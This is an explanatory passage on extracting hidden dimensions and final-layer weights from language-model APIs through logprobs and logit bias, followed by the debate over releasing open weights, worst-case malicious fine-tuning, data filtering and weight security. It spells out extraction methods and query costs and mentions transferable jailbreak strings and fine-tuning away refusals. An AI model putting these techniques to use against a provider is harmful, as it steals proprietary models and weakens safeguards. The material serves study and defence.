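The most precise earlier attacks computed the weights of ReLU networks from the bends in their output. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, this method recovered a digit-recognising network with 100,000 parameters in under an hour, using about three million queries. The copy's output was within 2<sup>−25</sup> (about 0.00000003) of the original's on every input. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023) extended the method to a network with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million parameters in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. The attack in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) used only the model's top label, and took several hours on one processor core for a network with 100,000 parameters.

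These attacks do not work on a transformer behind an API, which accepts only text and returns numbers of limited precision. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that the attacks typically rely on 64-bit arithmetic, while large models commonly use 16 bits or fewer. GPT-3 also has more than 100,000 times as many parameters as the network that Canales-Martínez and colleagues extracted. Carlini and colleagues therefore started from the output and did not try to extract the inner layers.

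### Finding the width

The last layer multiplies the hidden state, of length *h*, by the matrix *W* to give the logits. The vocabulary is usually many times larger than *h*, so the logits cannot all vary independently.

Take a model with three tokens and a hidden dimension of 2, in which

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first logit is then the first hidden number, the second logit is the second hidden number, and the third is their sum. Three prompts with hidden states (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, 2) give the logits (1, 2, 3), (3, 1, 4) and (2, 2, 4). An attacker who sees only the logits can still notice that the third list is a combination of the other two:

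$$(2, 2, 4) = 0.8 \cdot (1, 2, 3) + 0.4 \cdot (3, 1, 4)$$

The same is true of every further prompt, because all the logit vectors lie on one plane. The rank of a collection of vectors is the number of independent vectors in it. Here the rank is 2, the same as the hidden dimension. In general, if the attacker collects the logits for *n* prompts as the columns of a matrix *Q*, then *Q* = *WH*, where the columns of *H* are the hidden states. The rank of *Q* is at most *h*, and it equals *h* once the attacker has enough varied prompts, unless the model leaves some of its dimensions unused.

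Real APIs return rounded numbers, so no vector is an exact combination of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore computed the singular values of *Q*, which measure how far the collection of vectors extends in each of several perpendicular directions. In the toy case they are about 7.86, 1.48 and 0, with the last being 0 because the vectors all lie in a plane. If an error turned the third vector into (2.01, 2, 4), the last singular value would be about 0.004. The attacker sorts the values and finds the largest ratio between neighbours. The first value is about five times the second, but the second is more than 300 times the third, so the largest drop comes after the second value and the hidden dimension is 2.

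The group tested the method on six open-weight models, and its estimate of the width was off by at most one for five of them. It gave 1,599 instead of 1,600 for the full GPT-2 and the correct 8,192 for the largest LLaMA. For the smallest GPT-2, it gave 757 instead of 768 because 11 of that model's dimensions have almost no effect at ordinary precision.

### Recovering the layer

The same calculation, singular value decomposition, also gives the matrix *W* multiplied by an unknown *h*-by-*h* matrix, *G*. In the toy case, the attacker learns which plane the logits lie on but not which two axes the model uses on it.

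No query can determine *G*. Suppose we double the first column of *W* and halve the first hidden number. The hidden state (1, 2) becomes (0.5, 2), and the logits are still 1, 2 and 3. Carlini and colleagues proved that, in all the common transformer designs, the earlier layers can be adjusted to produce the changed hidden states without altering any answer. Many large models store weights as 4-bit or 8-bit numbers, and in principle only one choice of *G* would give every weight a permitted value, but finding that choice is computationally intractable in general.

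To measure accuracy, the researchers found the *G* that best aligned the recovered matrix with each open model's real *W*, then measured the remaining error. A typical entry was wrong by between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for a random matrix.

### Reading the hidden logits

No commercial API known to the group returned all the logits. OpenAI's API returned the logprobs of the five most likely tokens and let customers set a logit bias from −100 to 100 on up to 300 tokens. A customer could recover every logit by combining these two features, which seem harmless separately.

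Let *R* be the most likely token and *i* any other, with logits *z<sub>R</sub>* and *z<sub>i</sub>*. The attacker adds a bias *B* to token *i*, large enough to bring it into the top five, and reads both logprobs:

$$y_i = z_i + B - \log S \qquad\qquad y_R = z_R - \log S$$

*S* is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits after the bias, and it is the same in both equations. Subtracting the first from the second removes it:

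$$z_R - z_i = y_R - y_i + B$$

(Carlini and colleagues print *B* with a minus sign on this side of the equation, which contradicts their own formula for the logprob.)

The first section's example had "mat", "sofa" and "moon" with logits of 2, 1 and 0. If an API returns only the top two logprobs, "moon" never appears. A bias of 5 on "moon" brings it to the top, and the API returns −0.066 for "moon" and −3.066 for "mat". The formula gives −3.066 + 0.066 + 5 = 2, the true difference between the logits of "mat" and "moon". The attacker cannot learn the absolute values, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the differences are enough for the attack.

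With five logprobs per reply and one used for the reference token, each query reveals four logits. OpenAI's babbage, one of the smaller GPT-3 models, has a hidden dimension of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Finding the width takes slightly more than 2,048 prompts, with the logits of slightly more than 2,048 tokens for each:

$$\frac{2{,}048 \times 2{,}048}{4} \approx 1.05 \text{ million queries}$$

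For the layer, the attacker needs the logits of the whole vocabulary:

$$\frac{2{,}048 \times 50{,}257}{4} \approx 25.7 \text{ million queries}$$

Both figures are within the limits that Carlini and colleagues report, which are 4 million and 40 million.

They also found a way to get more logits from each query. If the attacker biases one token very strongly and four others slightly less, the model writes the first token over and over. Each repetition creates a new, longer prompt, for which the API returns four more logits. Ten repetitions reveal 40 logits for 11 billed tokens, whereas ten separate queries would use at least 20.

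### OpenAI's models

OpenAI gave the group permission to attack five models that it offered on 1 January 2024:

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

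The researchers recovered the layers of only ada and babbage. To protect the weights, they did not recover those of the other three models, and instead used the models' sizes to estimate what it would cost. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. After alignment by *G*, the two recovered layers matched the real ones with a typical error below 0.0007 per weight. Outsiders who extract something from a commercial model can rarely check it against the original, so this confirmation makes the result unusually reliable.

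At OpenAI's request, the group did not publish the widths of the GPT-3.5 models, and it deleted the data from the attack. It had also worked out from the ada and babbage data that both models used LayerNorm, one of two common kinds of normalisation. LayerNorm subtracts an average from the hidden state, which removes a dimension that the attacker can detect as missing.

Carlini and colleagues say they thought of the method in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on the APIs of the time. They warned the affected companies in December and waited 90 days before publishing.

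### The same discovery as a tool for customers

During those 90 days, another group, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), found the same weakness. For *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, they collected nearly 6,000 sets of logits from gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024. OpenAI's servers did not always give the same answer to the same query, so they treated the replies as coming from several slightly different copies of the model and identified each copy by the difference between two logprobs they had not biased.

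The singular values dropped sharply between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. Finlayson and colleagues guessed that the true width was 4,096, reasoning that developers usually choose powers of two and that faulty replies can only make a model look wider. They noted that models of this width typically have about 7 billion parameters, though some designs have many more and use only some of them for each token. The upper limit of about 4,650 is better supported than the guess, since Carlini and colleagues' list of confirmed widths includes 1,536 for babbage-002 and 1,600 for the full GPT-2, neither of which is a power of two. The upper limit alone was commercially interesting because the largest GPT-3 was much wider, with a hidden dimension of 12,288.

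An attacker who knows the plane, or in a real model the *h*-dimensional space, also needs fewer queries to read further outputs. In the toy case the third logit is always the sum of the other two, so the attacker needs to query only those two. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that a full set of logits would take about 800 queries instead of 20,000. This helps anyone who wants to imitate the model from its probabilities instead of its text.

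They were mainly interested in what customers could do with the information. Developers sometimes change a model without announcing it, and a customer can detect this by repeating an old prompt. If the toy model's logits change from (1, 2, 3) to (2, 3, 5), the new vector is still on the old plane, so *W* has probably stayed the same and the developer has changed either a hidden instruction or some earlier layers. If the logits become (1, 2, 4), which is not on the plane, the developer has changed *W* itself, as full fine-tuning would. In a test on saved versions of Pythia-70M, a small open model, logits from one version fitted that version's space but no other's, not even those of the versions saved just before and after it.

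The same check could expose a company that breaches an open-weight model's licence by selling the model as its own, unless the company has fine-tuned it slightly to escape detection. For these reasons, Finlayson and colleagues thought the benefits of this access outweighed the harm and developers did not need to change their APIs. A rival gains little from knowing a model's width, while customers have few other ways to check which model a developer is serving them.

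### How far the API changes helped

Google restricted its API first, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. A customer reported in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Logit_bias does not work now*, that a bias still affected which token the model chose but no longer changed the logprobs. According to another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, OpenAI also began to return the top 20 logprobs instead of five. The longer list does not restore the old access, because a bias can no longer bring an unlikely token into it. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so the attack did not work on its models.

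The change made the attack more expensive but still possible, because the bias still affects which token the model picks. Suppose the model always picks the most likely token, which is normally "mat". The attacker adds 50 to the logit of "moon". If the model now picks "moon", the gap between the two logits is less than 50, and the attacker tries 25 next. If the gap is between 0 and 100, fourteen such steps find it to within 0.01.

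Biasing many tokens at once takes fewer queries, because each reply shows that the returned token's logit plus its bias was higher than every other token's. Carlini and colleagues' best version needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query before the change. At that rate, extracting Babbage's layer would take about 380 million queries instead of 25.7 million. There is little room for improvement, because a reply that names one of 300 tokens carries only about eight bits of information.

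For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that finding the space from chosen tokens alone would cost about $16,000, compared with about $2,700 for their own method, which uses logprobs. An attacker could pay this once and publish the result for others to use. The price would deter a curious customer but not a large company, which would have little use for the layer anyway.

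Stricter limits can leak too. Carlini and colleagues imagined an API that returns only the winner's logprob and accepts no bias except −1. In the running example, "mat" has a probability of 0.665. Lowering the logit of "moon" by 1 raises this to 0.705, because softmax shares out what "moon" has lost. The size of the increase depends on how probable "moon" was to begin with:

$$p_{\text{moon}} = \frac{0.665/0.705 - 1}{1/e - 1} \approx 0.09$$

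This attack takes one query per logit but is much less precise, because the increases are usually tiny.

Removing logit bias would stop all of these attacks, but customers could no longer use it to block unwanted words or force answers into a fixed format. OpenAI still documents the setting, with the same range of −100 to 100. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026) also studies APIs that accept a bias and return only the chosen token, by examining how computers round numbers when they add the bias.

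*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, showed that the logprobs from a single reply are also enough to work out the number format of a model's logits. Softmax shifts all the logits by the same amount to produce the logprobs. If the original logits were in a low-precision format, one shift will return all 20 logprobs to values that the format allows. The paper found that GPT-4 used 32-bit logits and the later GPT-4o used a 16-bit format.

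It is less clear how many companies still offer logprobs. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that OpenAI was the only major provider that did. But Zhang and colleagues also tested Google's Gemini 2.0, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that 164 services, including xAI's, returned logprobs, out of the 710 it could reach through the marketplace OpenRouter. Many of the 164 probably served open-weight models, whose developers have no weights to protect.

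### Outputs as signatures

Since a model's logits lie in a space that no other model shares, they can identify the model that produced them. But anyone who has found the space can invent new logits that lie in it, so this signature is easy to forge. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) proposed one that is harder to forge. Nearly all modern models normalise the hidden state just before the last layer, which puts every hidden state on a sphere. *W* then stretches and rotates the sphere into an ellipsoid, the higher-dimensional version of an ellipse. In the toy model, the logits would lie on a single ellipse within the plane.

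An attacker who found the ellipsoid would know *W* up to a rotation or reflection, which leaves about half as many numbers unknown as finding only the space does. But fitting the ellipsoid takes about *h*<sup>2</sup>/2 sets of logits, while finding the space takes only about *h*. At OpenAI's prices of September 2025, the queries for the ellipsoid would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. For a model with 70 billion parameters at GPT-4 Turbo's prices, they would cost more than $16 million.

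Computation time is an even greater obstacle. It grows with the sixth power of the hidden dimension *h*, so doubling *h* multiplies it by 64. Finlayson and colleagues recovered the ellipsoid of a model with one million parameters and a hidden dimension of 64. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimated that doing the same for a 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years, but they warned against relying on the figure and could not rule out a faster method.

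They suggested using the ellipsoid as a secret key. The law could require a developer to deposit it with a trusted third party. If a user then sued over a harmful answer and the developer denied having produced it, the third party could check whether the answer's logprobs lay on the ellipsoid. The scheme works only if the user has the logprobs, which most services do not return.

*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) examines what an API reveals when it lists tokens in order of probability without giving the probabilities. A model whose hidden dimension is smaller than its vocabulary can produce only some orders. In the paper's example, a model with seven tokens and a hidden dimension of 3 can produce only 352 of the 5,040 possible orders. In a real model the share is so small that a long ranking from one model is almost certainly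 impossible for any other model to produce.

Investigators could use this to check whether leaked weights really belong to a withheld model. They would collect a few long rankings from the API and test whether the weights could have produced them. A match is strong evidence that the leak is real, because constructing false weights to fit the rankings is intractable in the worst case. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because genuine weights could also fail the test if the thief had compressed them or the developer had since updated the model. Finlayson and colleagues found that one further training step, or storing the weights at lower precision, changed the signature completely.

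An API that hides probabilities but reveals the full ranking of tokens can also leak the last layer. The group replaced each logit with its token's rank and applied the method of Carlini and colleagues. The singular values still dropped sharply after the *h*th, which revealed the width, and the calculation produced an approximate copy of the last layer of Pythia-70M.

The finding weakens one defence that Carlini and colleagues had suggested, replacing logit bias with a list of tokens that the model must not use. A customer can ban the most likely token, see which one takes its place, ban that too, and continue until they have the whole ranking. Finlayson and colleagues recommended limiting the number of top-ranked tokens that customers can see to no more than the hidden dimension, which was enough to protect the layer in their tests on Pythia-70M and on a model with 8 billion parameters.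 A list of 20 tokens and a ban on at most 300 are both far below that limit.

### Beyond the last layer

The last layer is a small part of a large model. The full GPT-2 has a hidden dimension of 1,600 and a vocabulary of 50,257, so *W* contains about 80 million of its 1.5 billion parameters, or about 5%. The share falls from 31% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.4% in the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, because the inner layers grow much faster than the last one as models get larger. The attacker still does not know *G*, and cannot generate text without the other layers.

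Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer, but thought it might help with other attacks. They also doubted that their method could recover a second layer, because it relies on the last step being a plain multiplication, and a single nonlinear operation would break it. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) still described complete recovery as impractical for models with billions of parameters.

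Some theorists have tried to learn the whole model's behaviour instead of its weights. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) extends the rank argument from single tokens to sequences. The argument concerns a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible continuation, filled with the model's scores. In real models, a much smaller set of numbers describes this table well. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, proved that an efficient algorithm can learn any model with this property from its logits. "Efficient" means that the work does not grow exponentially, but it could still take more computation than any attacker could manage. The algorithm also needs the logits, which developers have made harder to obtain.

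Other researchers have returned to computing weights, now in the components of transformers. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies how queries can reveal the weights of attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another, but in a simplified setting that its authors say has no immediate implications. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) recovers the directions of the hidden weights in a feed-forward block, then fits the remaining parameters to make a close working copy. Such blocks hold a large fraction of a transformer's parameters. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) attacks a similar block from Qwen3-0.6B, an open-weight model. Both feed-forward attacks require feeding chosen numbers directly into one block and reading its raw output, whereas an API customer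 can only send text to the first layer and see the output of the last.

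## 2023 to 2025: The argument over releasing full weights

Customers could compute at most the last layer of a commercial model through its API, so the developer still decided whether outsiders got the rest. In July 2023, Meta put Llama 2 online for anyone to download, four months after someone leaked its predecessor. OpenAI and Anthropic sold access to GPT-4 and Claude 2 that year but withheld the weights, and DeepMind kept its model Chinchilla entirely private.

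*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) made the fullest case for withholding weights, arguing that some models of the near future would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) found that researchers had not yet measured the dangers well enough to judge them. Some of its 25 authors worked for organisations that publish weights, including Meta and Hugging Face. The disagreement was limited, because Seger and colleagues thought openness had so far done more good than harm. They also thought the models of 2023 arguably could not yet cause the extreme harms the group feared, such as biological attacks or the disruption of critical infrastructure.

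### Nobody can recall a published file

A developer can restrict a model behind an API but not one that people have downloaded, as OpenAI had argued when it chose an API for GPT-3. Seger and colleagues stressed that users sometimes discover a model's abilities months after its release, so tests beforehand cannot establish whether it is safe to release.

A developer who withholds a model can still publish it later, which is a reason to wait even when harm is unlikely. Suppose that publishing would bring 1 unit of benefit a month, that there is a 10% chance the model would enable 100 units of harm, and that six months of study would show whether it does. Waiting gives up 6 units of benefit and avoids an expected 10 units of harm. If the chance of harm is only 5%, waiting avoids an expected 5 units, less than the benefit it gives up. The case for waiting is also weaker if the study is unlikely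 to find the danger, or if someone else publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

Permanence helps science, however. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that companies regularly retire the models behind their APIs, after which nobody can repeat an experiment that used them. A downloaded model stays the same for as long as someone keeps the file.

### Safeguards and monitoring

Developers restrict a model's behaviour mainly by putting filters around it and training it to refuse certain requests. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave out the filters and fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. Seger and colleagues thought this took about as much knowledge as a graduate course in machine learning provides. Fine-tuning might also strengthen a dangerous ability, though this is harder because it requires suitable training data.

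Publishing an improved version doesn't solve the problem. People install ordinary software updates because they benefit from them, but a safety update often removes something the model could do, so the users who most want the forbidden behaviour have the most reason to keep the old version.

Kapoor and colleagues replied that users can also train away the safeguards of a withheld model if its developer offers fine-tuning through an API. But the developer can inspect the training data and close a user's account. The difference between open and withheld models is therefore smaller than it first appears, and its size depends on how carefully the developer checks.

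The developer of an open-weight model also does not see what people do with it. A commercial hosting service knows which models it is running and could cooperate with the developer to detect misuse, but nobody can do this for a model on a private machine. Running a model is also cheap. Seger and colleagues estimated that processing a 750-word prompt with the largest Llama 2 cost between 0.2 and 6 cents.

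### Attacks on other models

Access to one model's weights can help people attack another. Seger and colleagues cited researchers who used the weights of Llama 2 and Vicuna to calculate strings of text that made the models obey harmful requests. The same strings worked to some extent on GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard, whose weights the researchers did not have. In 2020, Wallace, Stern and Song had similarly used copies of commercial translation systems to find errors in the originals.

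An open release can therefore create risks for companies that had no part in it. But defenders can also use the weights to find weaknesses, and in this case researchers found and reported the flaw. To judge which side gains more, Seger and colleagues borrowed questions from Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe. The questions are whether attackers or defenders would have obtained the knowledge anyway, how well each can use it, whether a solution exists, how many people will help to find it, and how easily it will reach everyone who needs it.

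For ordinary software, publishing flaws is usually better than withholding them, because attackers are likely to find them anyway, and a patch often fixes a flaw completely and installs automatically. Model developers, by contrast, often do not know why a model misbehaves, and retraining may reduce a fault without removing it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would increasingly favour attackers as models became more capable.

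### Rivals and hostile states

Foreign governments and competitors can also download a published model. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips partly to slow China's AI development, but a Chinese laboratory that downloads finished weights does not need the chips used to train them. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticised on these grounds an American export rule of January 2025 that covered certain closed weights but excluded any published ones.

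The usual reply is that the world would still have open models if American ones were withheld. In August 2026 an article in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, argued that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build their own leading models. It said that many also cannot afford to depend on closed ones, so they would turn to Chinese weights if no American ones were available.

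American companies were already using Chinese models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* describes a 2026 congressional investigation which found that Airbnb used models from the Chinese company Alibaba for customer support. Anysphere had built the main model for its programming tool, Cursor, on a model from China's Moonshot AI. These cases weaken the argument from rivalry but do not refute it, because Chinese developers could still learn from American weights that were better than their own.

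### What withholding costs

Some research is impossible without the weights. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how a network produces its answers, need to read and change the numbers inside it. Other research is possible through an API, but the developer's safeguards interfere with it. Kapoor and colleagues cited a study that simulated human behaviour online, including abusive speech, which most closed models would suppress.

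Seger and colleagues agreed that poor access to models hampered academic safety research, but doubted that publishing the largest models would help much. In 2023 interpretability methods were not yet practical on models of that size, and many academics lacked the computers to run such models. They preferred a "research API", which would give chosen researchers deeper access than customers had. Someone would still have to choose the researchers, which critics had already objected to in OpenAI's academic programme.

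Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims, as Hugh Zhang had demanded for GPT-2. Anyone can run the tests, including people the developer would not have invited. Kapoor and colleagues cautioned that checkers need more than the weights. If the training data are secret, nobody can tell whether a high test score reflects ability or whether the test questions were in the training data.

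Paid outside testers are a partial substitute for releasing full weights. Seger and colleagues described an OpenAI trial that offered a total of $20,000 in API credit for reports of safety failures in ChatGPT. It attracted more than 1,500 submissions, but few revealed problems that OpenAI's own testers had missed. Seger and colleagues also wanted governments to consider compulsory audits.

Privacy is harder to provide without releasing weights publicly. A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patients' or customers' records to another company. In CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026), a vice president of Mistral, a French company that publishes weights, said that financial firms use open models to build cyber defences suited to their own needs. Among the alternatives Seger and colleagues discussed, only private downloads for approved users would offer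 the same protection, and each recipient adds to the risk that the weights will leak.

The remaining arguments concern competition and power. Companies that can download a model don't have to pay its developer's prices or rely on the developer staying in business. Kapoor and colleagues also warned that when many products rely on one model, they may all fail in the same way. They compared this with Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that threatened a large share of the world's computers because so many used the same kinds of processor. A developer that withholds its weights also alone decides how the model responds on disputed subjects, while users of an open model can change its behaviour.

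Open weights do not remove these inequalities. Developers of open-weight models see fewer of their users' conversations, which makes the models harder to improve. Training a leading model in 2023 cost $10 million to $100 million in computing alone. As Shevlane had objected earlier, being able to modify a model gives people no say in how others use theirs.

In July 2026, 32 companies and industry organisations, including OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, repeated most of the case for release in a joint statement. According to *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, they conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that a few closed models could become single points of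 failure. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* observed that most of the supporters had a business interest in open models. It also relayed a *New York Times* report that OpenAI was privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models.

### Between closed and open

Many of these arguments treat release as a choice between two options. Irene Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's report on releasing GPT-2, described a wider range after she moved to Hugging Face. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels of access. The examples here come from the history of language models:

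| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only a description | Chinchilla |
| Gradual or staged | More of the model over time | GPT-2 in 2019 |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's website | ChatGPT |
| Cloud or API | Access for their own programs | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not everything else | Llama 2 |
| Fully open | Weights, code, data and documentation | GPT-J |

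Solaiman saw a tension between concentrating power and limiting risk across the whole range of release options. A developer can choose different levels for different users, as Meta did when it gave the first LLaMA only to researchers. The last two steps are more serious than the others because a developer cannot reverse them. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) also rejected a simple choice between open and closed, and warned that existing rules were unfit for open models that were quickly catching up with closed ones.

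### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what people could already do:

$$\text{marginal risk} = \text{expected harm with open weights} - \text{expected harm without them}$$

The second term includes harm from closed models and from older tools such as web search. If a model gives instructions that anyone can find in a library, publishing the model adds little danger, even if the instructions themselves are dangerous.

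*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of the assessment. Applied to one misuse, finding flaws in software in order to break into computers, they might run as follows:

1. Specify the threat. A criminal group uses an open-weight model to find an unknown flaw in a common program, then breaks into the companies that use it.
2. Assess the existing risk. Such groups already find or buy flaws, and programs that search for them automatically are much older than language models.
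3. Assess the existing defences. Software companies use the same search programs, pay outsiders to report flaws, and send out patches.
4. Look for evidence of added harm. A suitable experiment would compare how many exploitable flaws similar teams find with the open model, with a monitored closed model, and with older tools alone.
5. Ask how hard the added harm is to prevent. A company can run the same model on its own code before criminals do, but many customers are slow to install patches.
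6. State the assumptions, for example that the model is not much better than existing tools and that defenders will use it as quickly as attackers.

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of automated flaw-finding to be low, based on experience with earlier technology. The assumptions in the last step have since become less safe. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its model Mythos because it was so good at finding flaws, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. An open-weight model of equal ability would give criminals a capability that the tools of 2024 did not. No such model seems to have been public that July, when The Decoder reported that even recent open models were far behind the best Western ones on cybersecurity tests. A finding of low marginal risk therefore applies only to a particular model at a particular time.

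The researchers examined seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams and biological weapons, and found that past studies had mostly not measured the added harm. That leaves open who should provide the evidence. Seger and colleagues wanted developers to assess the risks before releasing a powerful model, because they could not undo the release. Someone who thinks openness has usually been beneficial will instead ask for evidence of harm before restricting it. The added-harm test also shares a weakness with GPT-2's staged release, because each published model raises the baseline against which the next is judged.

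### What governments decided

The US government first took a position on releasing full weights in July 2024, in a report that President Biden had ordered from the Commerce Department. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, wrote the report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). "Dual-use" means that a model has both civilian and dangerous uses. According to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the agency used a marginal-risk analysis and concluded that the government should not restrict the publication of weights.

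Its main reason was uncertainty. The agency found it hard to predict what future models would be able to do. It thought the marginal risks and benefits would be extremely difficult to measure even with perfect predictions, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024). It therefore advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and act if necessary, and did not rule out restrictions on access.

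One measurement it recommended was the delay between when a new ability appears in closed models and when it appears in open ones, as the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* records. This delay can serve as a warning period. If open models follow a year behind, the government has a year to prepare for a danger that appears in a closed model. The plan works only if officials watch closely and can act within that time. Once an open model is released, they cannot recall it if it turns out to be dangerous.

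The US government has imposed no general limit on publishing weights since then. The export rule of January 2025 never restricted published weights, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) reports that the administration formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. In Europe, the AI Act exempts open models from some of its obligations.

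In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary programme in which companies submit their most advanced models for review before release. Officials said at a meeting on 4 August that the programme would not cover open-weight models, according to unnamed sources cited by The Straits Times. CNN added that the exclusion applied "at least for now". *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the administration had still not published the framework by October.

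The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a government has more reason to test a model before release if nobody can withdraw it afterwards. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but says that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks, as should developers of closed models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for compulsory reviews of both open and closed models. However, many of the leading open models were Chinese, and a voluntary American programme could not have made their developers take part.

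US policymakers have concentrated on Chinese models instead. In July 2026, officials considered restricting particular ones, and *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that the Chinese government was considering export limits of its own. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The chairmen of two congressional committees later proposed barring Chinese models from federal systems, but acknowledged that the United States had no open models that matched them on price and performance.

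### Testing a model at its worst

If users can remove a model's safeguards after release, its developer needs to know what the model can do without them. OpenAI tried to measure this before publishing gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025. Eric Wallace, who had studied imitation at Berkeley, led the work with Olivia Watkins. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes their method, malicious fine-tuning, in which they trained the model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and cybersecurity.

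For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The model could browse the web during this training. For cybersecurity, they trained it to write and run code in contests where the goal is to break into a practice system. They then compared the altered versions with other open and closed models.

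The altered gpt-oss performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below "High", the level at which OpenAI's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. It might have slightly increased what open-weight models could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the state of the art. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

The method is a clear improvement on testing a model as its developer intends people to use it, but it only estimates the worst case, since outsiders may later find better training methods and have no time limit for doing so. The study covers two fields, so it does not settle questions about propaganda or fraud. By comparing the model with other open models, OpenAI also accepted a possible small increase over the latest baseline, as it had with GPT-2.

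### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A different approach is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. Ordinary safety training teaches a model not to output what it has learned, but a little further training can undo this. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tests whether removing the material from the training data works better. The researchers built a multi-stage filter to remove documents related to biological threats, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the remaining data.

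They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the missing subject. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods, applied after training, had withstood. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

The filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt, as a search tool might. OpenAI's testers gave gpt-oss web access during training, and a misuser could also connect a model to a search engine. *Deep Ignorance* therefore recommends filtering as one defence among several.

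Both the attack and the models were small. By the rule *C* ≈ 6*ND*, training a model of 6.9 billion parameters on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, roughly a 25,000th of what GPT-3 needed. A wealthy attacker could afford far more, so the result shows that filtering makes an attack more expensive, but not that it prevents one. Filtering also works best for knowledge contained in documents that a filter can recognise. It would be much harder to remove the ability to attack computers without also removing the ability to program them.

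### Keeping the file safe

All the arguments for withholding assume that the developer can keep the file from thieves. In its 2024 report on securing weights, RAND defined five security levels by the attackers that each should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
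| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their ordinary work | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
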